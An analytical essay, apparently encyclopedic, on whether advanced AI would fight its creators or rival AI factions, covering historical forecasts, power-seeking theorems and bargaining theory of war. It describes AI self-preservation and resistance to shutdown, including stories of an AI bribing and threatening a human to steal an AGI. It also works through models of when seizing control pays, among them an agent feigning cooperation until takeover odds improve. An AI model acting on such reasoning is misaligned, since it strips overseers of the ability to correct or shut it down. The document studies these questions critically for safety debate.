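# Whether a machine civilisation would fight its biological creators and its own rival factions

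## What is being predicted, and where the idea came from

One forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is that machines far more capable than people will fight for power once they no longer need the people who built them. They would fight their makers and, after splitting into rival camps, one another. If they spread beyond the Earth, they might also fight the civilisations they met there. The idea of machines as a rival form of life goes back at least to 1863, and philosophers, computer scientists and astronomers still disagree about its implications. Some who expect such machines also expect peace, while others think humans will be displaced without a fight.

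### Who would fight whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. A superintelligence can still depend on its makers, for example if human crews repair the power lines to its data centre. A successor machine civilisation is a population of AI systems that runs its own economy, makes its own decisions and does not need its makers. On Earth those makers are humans; around another star they could be any species able to build computers. The population may contain factions, which are groups of AI systems that act together for shared goals against other such groups.

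Most people imagine a war between machines and their makers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes such a war in one of several stories about how AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. A social media company's AI works out that humans could switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a copy of an AGI, and the two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humans side with them. A world war follows between people who accept the new rulers and people who don't, and the machines' side wins. The survivors live pleasantly for a while, without noticing that the machines have built a robot economy that doesn't need them. The machines then break up the living world for materials, humans included. The story illustrates how such a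 catastrophe could happen, but it isn't evidence that anything of the kind will.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) imagined fully automated companies setting up research divisions in space. When a parent company fails, its division drifts out of reach of human law, redesigns itself and perhaps claims territory near a planet or the sun. Moravec called these beings "Exes", a name that also covers people who have given up their legal humanity to become machines. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours is likely to end as raw material for one of them, but he expected surrenders, compromises and mergers to settle most of their quarrels. Critch and Tsimerman also describe machines fighting machines, but theirs are weapons in a human war, carrying out policies that human leaders wrote. States hand their borders to drone fleets with hard-coded red lines, one violation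 sets off another, and the drones go on fighting as the populations of those states die out.

War between civilisations needs a different explanation, because the two sides would be strangers. Suppose a machine civilisation from Earth sends probes to a star a hundred light years away and finds another civilisation there, biological or mechanical. A message takes a century each way. The two sides share no market, law or history of dealing with each other, and each has to guess what the other will have become by the time anything it sends arrives.

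Evidence about one of these conflicts may be of little use in predicting another. An AI system that resists its operators' attempts to switch it off provides some evidence about conflict between machines and their makers, but almost none about whether two machine factions could strike a bargain, and even less about strangers a century apart.

### War, competition and displacement

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein defines war as "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". This definition excludes much of what people fear from AI. If an ASI released a plague without warning and killed everyone in a week, that would be a massacre rather than a sustained conflict.

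It also leaves out competition under shared rules. On Moravec's future Earth, automated companies compete for human customers, pay heavy taxes and have corporate law built into their software. A competitor can destroy a company by bankrupting it, without attacking it. Force is kept in reserve for outlaws, much as it is in an ordinary market with courts and police.

Displacement is harder to classify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any coordinated bid for power by AI. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it pays. They then use their growing wealth to push governments and culture towards accepting the change, which makes them richer still, while the feedback that kept institutions responsive to people breaks down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a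 possible outcome in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. The losing side in an existential conflict is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future, so displacement can leave humanity in the same position as the loser of such a conflict, without a war.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption. In one account, people hand over decision after decision and never challenge the systems that take them. If people did resist, displacement might turn violent. In another scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, nobody intends to kill anyone. Solar panels become more profitable than farmland, food runs short, some humans rise up, and the machines kill them as pests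 while most of the rest starve. The killing is so one-sided that "war" seems the wrong word for it.

### What a prediction of war needs

A war of the predicted kind could happen only if the machines were independent of their makers, the two sides' goals clashed, both sides had enough power to fight, and there was no settlement that both would keep.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for AI independence, which is a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. If every person died, the machines would still run the mines, chip factories and power stations. She thought this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she called it more likely than not within ten years, and Lee called that timeline pretty unlikely.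 Cotra thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to carry out full human extinction. She considers self-sufficiency a late milestone and would also track weaker ones, such as how many human workers an AI population still needs. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, finds it hard to imagine that an ASI would need biological support at all.

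Fighting could begin before the machines are independent of humans, as it does in the story of the stolen AGI, where the machines have human allies. But machines that killed the people who kept their power on would also destroy themselves, and a machine faction that still relied on human patrons would probably end up fighting its patrons' wars.

An AI system's goals may clash with its makers' if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those they intended. Goldstein explains how this happens even to careful developers. A modern AI system acquires its goals through training rather than being given them directly, and the reward that developers use in training may only approximate what they want. Or the system may learn a goal that fits their intentions during training but departs from them in new surroundings. Conflict between machine factions depends instead on whether their goals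 differ from each other's. Two factions could both be misaligned but share a goal, which would leave them nothing to fight about. They could also clash despite being perfectly aligned, if their makers were enemies.

Goldstein confines his argument to machines of roughly human power. Systems much weaker than humanity could not mount a war. To become strong enough, AI systems would have to act together, and Goldstein sketches how they might: strikes at first, then pooled money for shared projects, then police forces to protect AI systems, and eventually taxes backed by the threat of force. He does not think they would need their own government, since loosely coordinated systems inside a weak state could fight a guerrilla war. At the other extreme, he remarks that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills. When one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it loses almost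 nothing by fighting, and the weaker side has nothing to bargain with. A forecast of war between ASI and humanity therefore depends on a period in which the machines can already resist and the humans can still hurt them. If the machines pass through that period quickly, or in hiding, the result might be extermination or neglect rather than war.

Rival superintelligences, on the other hand, could be well matched, but whether any would exist depends on how power is spread. In a unipolar world, where one agent holds decisive power, there could be no war between machine factions unless that agent broke up. In a multipolar world, several agents share power. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes a strict form of this case, in which the AI systems have different goals, each holds only part of the power, and none can destroy or control another. While those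 conditions held, the factions could fight, but none could be completely defeated.

Most conflicts do not end in war, as Goldstein points out, because war uses up resources that the two sides could have divided between them. Even well-armed rivals with opposed goals go to war only if something stops them making a deal. For example, they may disagree about who would win, or neither may be able to trust the other to honour the terms.

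Each kind of evidence in this debate bears on one or more of these links. Formal models of goal-seeking agents address whether goals would clash. Models of bargaining address settlement, while arguments from trade address both settlement and how long machines would go on needing people. Experiments on current AI models and incidents with deployed agents give some information about AI systems' goals and how well they can act together. Comparisons with evolution and history bear on goals, power and settlement, provided that machines are enough like animals or states. Calculations about interstellar war address whether one civilisation could use enough force against another. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations might show something about how the whole sequence has gone elsewhere, and surveys ask experts to judge the whole sequence at once.

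### From Butler to the artilects

The oldest of these arguments was already based on dependence. Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed Cellarius that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. In his account, people kept and improved the useful machines, which did for machines what natural selection does for living things. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

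Butler did not expect the successors to be cruel. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would treat them well because they needed them for feeding, for repairs and above all for building more machines. But he saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. In the letter's last paragraphs, he calls on humans to start a "war to the death" against every machine at once, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. He reworked the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and readers have disagreed ever since about how much of it is satire.

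Later fiction imagined both benevolent machines and deadly ones. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, recounts John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), in which a self-improving machine looks after all of a people's needs, decides that its presence is bad for them and leaves the planet. It also describes a story by Philip K. Dick in which the Western side in a long war designs killer robots to turn the tide.

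Moravec went furthest in predicting friendly machines. He wrote of a "worthy successor" to humanity, and in *Robot* (1999) he called intelligent machines "children of our minds". He imagined people on Earth living on taxes paid by robot companies, retired almost from birth, and keeping control because only humans can vote. Peace there depends on voters continuing to shape the companies' goals. He expected both predation and deals among the Exes, the machines beyond Earth that human voters can't control.

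Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, forecast a war between humans over whether to build machines far more intelligent than themselves. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) called such machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He could not rule out hostilities between humans and artilects, because machines that experiment on their own design might lose whatever sympathy for people their builders had given them. He also described a second conflict, between humans who want to build artilects ("Cosmists") and humans who want to stop them ("Terras", later "Terrans"). By the time of *The Artilect War* (2008), this second conflict had become his main prediction. In his scenario, as robots grow smarter each year, political parties form around the issue, followed by assassinations of company heads and sabotage of factories. The Terrans realise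 that they could not win once artilects exist, so they plan to strike first. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, and the war that follows kills billions.

The support for this is thin. De Garis gets his death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). At best, this indicates how deadly a major war would be and gives no reason to expect one. He also reports that audiences at his talks split about evenly, sometimes 60 to 40, on whether to build artilects. But these audiences chose to attend a talk on the subject, and voting no doesn't show a willingness to kill over it. The first-strike reasoning is more interesting because it requires only one side to believe that waiting means losing.

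No machine has to take part in that war. The Terrans fight because they fear what artilects might do later. If they win, nobody builds any, so the war could prevent a later one with machines. Bitter public division over AI would support de Garis's forecast, but it would not be evidence that machines would ever attack anyone.

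## Formal arguments that machines would seek power over their makers

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as survival and resources. If this is true, an AI system that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would have a reason to resist anyone who could switch it off or take away its computers, even though its goal isn't itself hostile to people.

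### From almost any goal to the same few means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines would seek power over their makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* sets out the reasoning, which starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. This says that intelligence does not favour one final goal over another, so a very capable system could want to make paperclips or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps the same goal, thinks better, has better technology and commands more resources. A capable agent will therefore probably pursue those five things, which could bring it into conflict with humans. Even a machine that only wants to calculate pi, one of Bostrom's examples,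 has a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove potential threats, and humans may be threats as well as a source of usable matter.

The argument needs two more steps to end in disaster, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. First, the makers find that the system isn't doing what they meant and try to correct it, which makes resistance useful to the system. Second, the system has by then become far more capable than its makers, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself, so it can resist successfully.

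These arguments rely on a doubtful inference. Bostrom claims that certain things would help an agent and concludes that it will probably pursue them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

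Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that forecasts of catastrophe depend on how far machines would pursue power. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. For a forecast of catastrophe to hold, machines would have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own.

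Some people reply to Gallow that resources and technology would cost a superintelligence much less than they cost us. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. His answer seems only partly right, because delay and the risk of failure hinder nearly any goal, and greater ability reduces both. But greater ability does not reduce a machine's reluctance to harm people, if it has any.

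In an early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), whether an agent takes resources from humans depends on how much it cares about the region they live in. The model, which Thorstad (2024) works through in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity, and the agent moves resources between them to maximise a total score. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it strips that region of resources whenever using them elsewhere raises its score. If it does care, but the region's condition can change its score by at most c, it still strips the region whenever it gains more than c elsewhere.

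Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since people use up things they care little about, such as coffee beans. He also notes that the weight the agent gives the human region is an input to the model. If designers set it high enough, the same theorems imply that the agent would move resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought human preferences were too complicated for a machine with independent preferences to satisfy, but their theorems don't establish this.

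### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; conference version 2021) tried to replace the intuition about "a wide range of goals" with a count. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions move it among a finite set of states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

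In their running example, the agent can go left into a room with a few options, go right into a room with slightly more, or enter a state that it can never leave, which stands for shutdown. They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent does from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer control it. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

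The theorem uses "most" in a special sense. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's values among the states, it is strictly better at least as often as it is strictly worse. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is "off", and all ten rewards differ. "Off" has the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid it in the other nine tenths.

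The general result is weaker than this example. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, the larger set contains the best outcome in at least as many shuffles of the rewards as the smaller. It follows that agents maximising average reward tend not to settle permanently in any particular state. Shutdown is a state they cannot leave, so they tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

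The assumptions are strong. The agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally in it, every shuffle counts equally, and the shutdown result applies to agents that don't discount the future. Even under these assumptions, seeking power isn't always optimal. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, the action that leads to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

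The theorem also doesn't include any makers. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when such agents would disempower anyone. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### When would seizing control pay?

Saklakov's unreviewed January 2026 preprint, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, includes the makers in its model, but mainly as a source of risk to the agent. The agent earns a reward r at every step while running. At each step there is a chance p that humans switch it off, after which it earns nothing. At any time it can seize control for a one-off loss of C, after which nobody can switch it off. It discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step.

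If the agent cooperates, it is still running at step t with probability (1 − p)^t, and a reward at that step is worth γ^t times as much as one now. Adding up all the steps gives

value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it seizes control immediately, it pays C, misses the current step's reward and then earns r for ever:

value of seizing control = γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50.25r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The agent attacks if C is below about 48.75r, because a shutdown risk of only 1% per step roughly halves the value of its future.

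Less patient agents have less reason to attack. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the agent attacks only if C is below about 3.74r. With γ = 0.5, it doesn't attack even when C is zero and it faces a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. When C is zero and p is 0.01, the agent attacks only if γ is above roughly 0.91.

Saklakov treats a misaligned agent as one whose rewards include no penalty for harming people, and a fully aligned agent as one for which that penalty is effectively infinite. Most of the interesting cases lie between these. In the main example, a penalty equal to 49 steps of reward would be enough to prevent conflict. The penalty needed grows with the agent's patience, and is about 908 steps of reward at a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Saklakov also cites Turner's theorem as if it covered almost every reward function, but the theorem's guarantee can cover as few as half the permutations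 of a reward function.

A larger weakness is the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. The extension that follows is the present author's own arithmetic, not Saklakov's. Suppose the attempt works with probability q and that failure is worth nothing, because humans then switch the agent off for good. It pays C either way. In the main example an attack is now worth 99qr − C, so the agent attacks only if

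q > (50.25 + C/r) / 99.

If the agent gives up nothing to make the attempt (C = 0), its chance of success, q, has to exceed about 51%. This threshold rises to 61% if C is 10r and 76% if C is 25r. It also depends heavily on γ and p. In the table, C is zero and values are in units of r.

| γ | p | Cooperating | Seizing control, if sure to work | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 0.51 |
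| 0.99 | 0.001 | 90.99 | 99 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 90.99 | 999 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 0.58 |

Cutting the shutdown risk to a tenth makes the agent much more cautious, because it has a secure future to lose. A more patient agent is willing to take greater risks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, it would try to seize power even with a 9% chance of success, because a small chance of a very long future is worth more to it than the time it can expect under human control.

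An agent that doesn't attack may only be waiting for a better chance, and an observer couldn't tell this from good behaviour. Saklakov's agent attacks at once or never, because in his model delay doesn't improve its position, and he notes that the analysis would become more complicated if it did. Suppose the agent in the main example has a 30% chance of success today but expects a 90% chance in twenty steps. Attacking now is worth 29.7r, never attacking is worth 50.25r, and cooperating for twenty steps and then attacking is worth about 76r, even after allowing for the risk that humans switch the agent off first. This is again the present author's arithmetic.

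### Does counting goals tell us anything?

One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem on optimal policies is that it addresses the wrong question. An agent trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but it doesn't follow that an agent that resists shutdown is trying to disempower anyone.

He also objects to counting states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. The theorem then implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If they really would, designers could easily fix the danger by adding such a network. If a clever agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them alike, the number of states reveals little about what it will do.

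He also doubts that an agent could easily have had the shuffled goals. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that person was never close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but makes crime hardly any more likely.

These objections seriously weaken the theorem as evidence about actual machines. They weaken Saklakov's model much less, since its agent avoids shutdown simply because it earns nothing while it is off. The agent would also avoid Dreamland if it earned nothing there.

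Gallow gets a different answer with his own count. He assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance and the desire for each outcome independent of the desire for any other. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of decisions, he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. The biases can be mild. In one of his illustrations, an agent picks among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

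Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what an agent can care about in each model. Gallow's agent can have preferences about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. For example, it may prefer to keep calculating pi rather than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. A bias towards having more choices needn't favour conquest either. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

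Neither count describes how anyone builds an AI system, because developers don't draw goals at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks this is getting easier, because language models can understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer doesn't show whether models act on such reasons when a goal is at stake. A later section covers experiments that test this.

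### Goals that are satisfied with little

The agent in Saklakov's model can gain reward indefinitely, and it would lose nearly all of its motive to seize control if its goal could be completed. Suppose its job takes ten rewarded steps and it cares about nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating until the job is done is worth about 9.15r, and seizing control first is worth 9.47r − C. The agent then attacks only if C is below about 0.32r, compared with 48.75r for the original agent. Even if C were zero, a takeover would need about a 97% chance of success to be worth attempting. These figures are also the present author's.

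But a limited goal can still be very hard to achieve. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It needs only one proof, but it might turn the planet and everyone on it into computers to find it. So the size of the reward matters less than how much effort the agent thinks the job will take and when it is willing to stop. Thorstad suggests building in limits, such as a ceiling on how much the agent can value any outcome, or an aversion to risk. That aversion would have to cover the risk of attacking, because an agent averse only to failing at its task might seize control as a precaution.

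A modest concern for others could also hold an agent back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, compare AI systems with nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it also gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The three philosophers are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power to some extent, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. In the model of regions, an agent's concern for people would still have to outweigh whatever it could gain by taking what they have.

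### Agents that do not maximise

Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goal, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes the means to the goals it has. In their view, dropping a goal isn't a failure to do this, because the agent no longer has the goal from then on. If they are right, a rational machine needn't fight to stop its makers from rewriting its goal.

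The argument works better against a claim about all rational agents than against a forecast about the ones people will build. A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that developers will probably build systems that judge the whole future by their present goals, because humans roughly do this, nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't, and current AI systems already seem to do it a bit. Such a system would count a change to its goals as a loss before it happened. Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's desires.

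A broader doubt is whether AI systems maximise anything. Turner's theorem covers only optimal policies, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, requires only that an agent's way of deciding be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. They prove that any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes meets this condition.

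Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on, will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. The prediction may therefore not apply to a system that has learned to imitate what a conscientious employee would do, without ranking outcomes at all. It also still relies on the counting over settings that Thorstad rejects.

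### From a motive to a fight

The formal work supports the claim that an agent has a motive to take power from its makers if it is patient, has a goal it can always advance further, cares little about people, and thinks its makers might switch it off. The models don't show how many real systems would meet these conditions.

Even a strong motive needn't lead to war, because war also requires humans who can still fight back. Saklakov argues that some kind of conflict would follow anyway. In his game, the humans either trust the agent or try to shut it down first, and the agent either cooperates or fights. If fighting would leave the agent no worse off than cooperating, humans who foresee this will strike first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. Human fear of an attack could also give the agent a reason to attack. Suppose an agent is sure of success but would incur a penalty C of 20r for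 attacking. At γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 0.1% per step, it cooperates, because attacking would be worthwhile only if C were below about 8r. If nervous operators raise the risk to 1%, the limit rises to 48.75r and the agent attacks.

Given the same numbers, operators would remove this agent's reason to fight if they could credibly promise to keep the risk at 0.1%. The game has no move for making such a promise, or for offering the agent anything in return for accepting human control. Whether the two sides could strike such a bargain and trust each other to keep it is a separate question from whether the machine wants power.

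## Why machines and humans might fail to reach a settlement

War destroys resources that the two sides could have divided peacefully, yet wars happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called this the central puzzle about war. He argued that most explanations don't solve it, because they show why a leader might want to fight but not why two rational leaders would fail to reach a settlement that both preferred to war. A machine's motive for seizing power likewise explains only why it might want to fight.

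Goldstein's paper in *AI & Society* applies Fearon's puzzle to humans and AGI systems with conflicting goals. He concludes that the chance of war is significant, though he doesn't put a number on it. The two sides may disagree about who would win, the machines may be growing stronger too fast for any deal to last, and there may be no shared conventions for keeping a war limited.

### Deals that both sides prefer to war

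Suppose machines and humans are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the machines win with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the machines and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the humans. The machines would accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and the humans would let them have up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The peaceful divisions between these limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, are called the bargaining range.

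If p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so any deal that gives the machines between 0.4 and 0.6 suits both. (The open preprint of Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what the other side expects from war, not the most it would concede.) The range is always d wide, because peace saves what a war would destroy. A side that is likely to win can demand a better deal, but its strength alone gives it no reason to fight.

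The model treats each side as a single rational actor and assumes that the two can divide the resources in any proportion. The second assumption matters less than it seems to. Fearon points out that princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and that rivals can often make up for an awkward division with payments or concessions on other issues. The two sides could even allocate something indivisible by lottery. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that a lottery with the same odds as the war would leave both sides better off than fighting, because it destroys nothing. The main difficulty with a lottery is getting the loser to hand over the prize.

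### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can vanish if both sides are too optimistic. Write p₁ for the machines' own estimate of their chance of winning and p₂ for the humans' estimate of the same chance. The machines demand at least p₁(1 − d), and the humans concede at most 1 − (1 − p₂)(1 − d). The demand exceeds the concession, and no deal exists, once

p₁ − p₂ > d / (1 − d).

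If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources (d = 0.2), the two sides' estimates of the machines' chance of winning can differ by up to 0.25 and still leave room for a deal. If the machines put their chance at 70% and the humans put it at 40%, the machines want at least 0.56 of the resources and the humans will give up at most 0.52, so no deal is possible. The limit rises with the destructiveness of the war, from about 0.05 if a twentieth of the resources would be destroyed to 1 if half would be. At a limit of 1, even the most extreme disagreement about who would win couldn't rule out a deal.

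Goldstein gives many reasons why people would find the machines' strength hard to judge. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The fighting might be over data and networks more than territory, biological weapons might not affect software, and people would have no earlier war of this kind to learn from. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and people have little insight into how they reach decisions.

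Goldstein accepts that this doesn't yet amount to disagreement, because the war might be equally hard for both sides to predict, and two sides that both think the odds are about even can still settle. The errors must also make at least one side overconfident, since humans who overrated the machines would offer them more and make a deal easier. His best reason for expecting overconfidence is that people who think of AI systems as permanently docile may treat their own victory as certain. In the example, they would then offer too little to satisfy machines that put their own chance of winning above 25%. That is plausible, but many people already fear AI and could just as easily overestimate it.

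Goldstein also suggests that machines and humans may analyse the same facts differently. Fearon would count this as a limit on someone's rationality, because two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. In his account, rational sides disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to hide or misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

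A machine that had found a weakness in a power grid's control system could reveal the weakness to get better terms, but the humans would then repair it.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), general advances in AI may not prevent such bargaining failures by default, because the failures come from strategic incentives. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a stronger result. If military strength is private knowledge, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even with a binding treaty. A strong side will settle only for a large share, so a weak side gains by pretending to be strong. Large demands therefore have to carry some risk of war to discourage the pretence.

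Private information explains why a war starts better than it explains why the war is fought to the finish. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years of fighting both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve. If ignorance were the only obstacle, they could settle then. An existential conflict between machines and humans would probably need another cause to keep it going, such as neither side being able to believe the other's promises.

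### When the machines are growing stronger

A commitment problem exists when a deal would benefit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it. Goldstein thinks a power shift, meaning a change over time in one side's chance of winning a war, could easily create this problem between machines and humans.

An example, using the present author's own arithmetic, shows how a settlement might fail. The two sides divide resources worth 1 in each of three rounds. The machines' chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first round and 0.9 from then on. A war destroys a fifth of the resources in that round and every later one, and the winner keeps the rest. If the humans fight in the first round, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round, or 1.68 in all.

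If the humans keep the peace, the most the machines can offer them in the first round is everything, which is worth 1. From the second round on, the machines could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round by fighting, so they will leave the humans at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 1.56 to the humans, who do better by attacking.

Both sides would do better than in an immediate war if the machines could credibly promise the humans 0.4 in each later round. The humans would get 1.8 instead of 1.68, and the machines 1.2 instead of 0.72. But the machines would have no reason to keep the promise once they were strong. If there were only two rounds, the humans would choose peace, which would give them 1.28 compared with 1.12 from war, because they would have less of a future to protect.

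Nobody in this example is mistaken, and the machines needn't be planning an attack. Fearon explains that a declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Powell gives a general condition for a sudden, lasting shift in power between patient rivals who expect to go on bargaining indefinitely. The declining side prefers war if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. With d = 0.2, any rise of more than 0.25 meets this condition, which is the same limit as for disagreement.

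Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a rise. AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they may come to speed up their own improvement. These are reasons to expect greater capabilities, but the model depends on a greater chance of winning a war. An AI system could become much better at research yet gain little military power while humans still controlled the factories and power stations. Humans might also use weaker AI systems to strengthen their own defences.

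Some concessions would shift power between the two sides. An AI system that was allowed to improve itself would become a stronger opponent, and one that accepted an off-switch would become a weaker one. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI system. Fearon finds the same difficulty in the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use the islands to demand more.

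Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. They also report that a series of small deals may avoid war if power grows smoothly with resources and the growing side can keep short-term promises. For example, humans might release computing power in instalments, each depending on how the machines had behaved since the last. This would fail if a small addition could produce a large jump in ability, a kind of shift that Goldstein considers among the most dangerous.

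An advantage to striking first could also undermine a deal. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither could punish a betrayal, because he would be dead. In the present model, no deal is stable if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 in the example. A cyberattack that disabled every off-switch might give the machines such an advantage, and a raid that cut the power to every data centre might give it to the humans. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves, since the European powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks they are more likely to make other problems worse by narrowing the range of stable deals.

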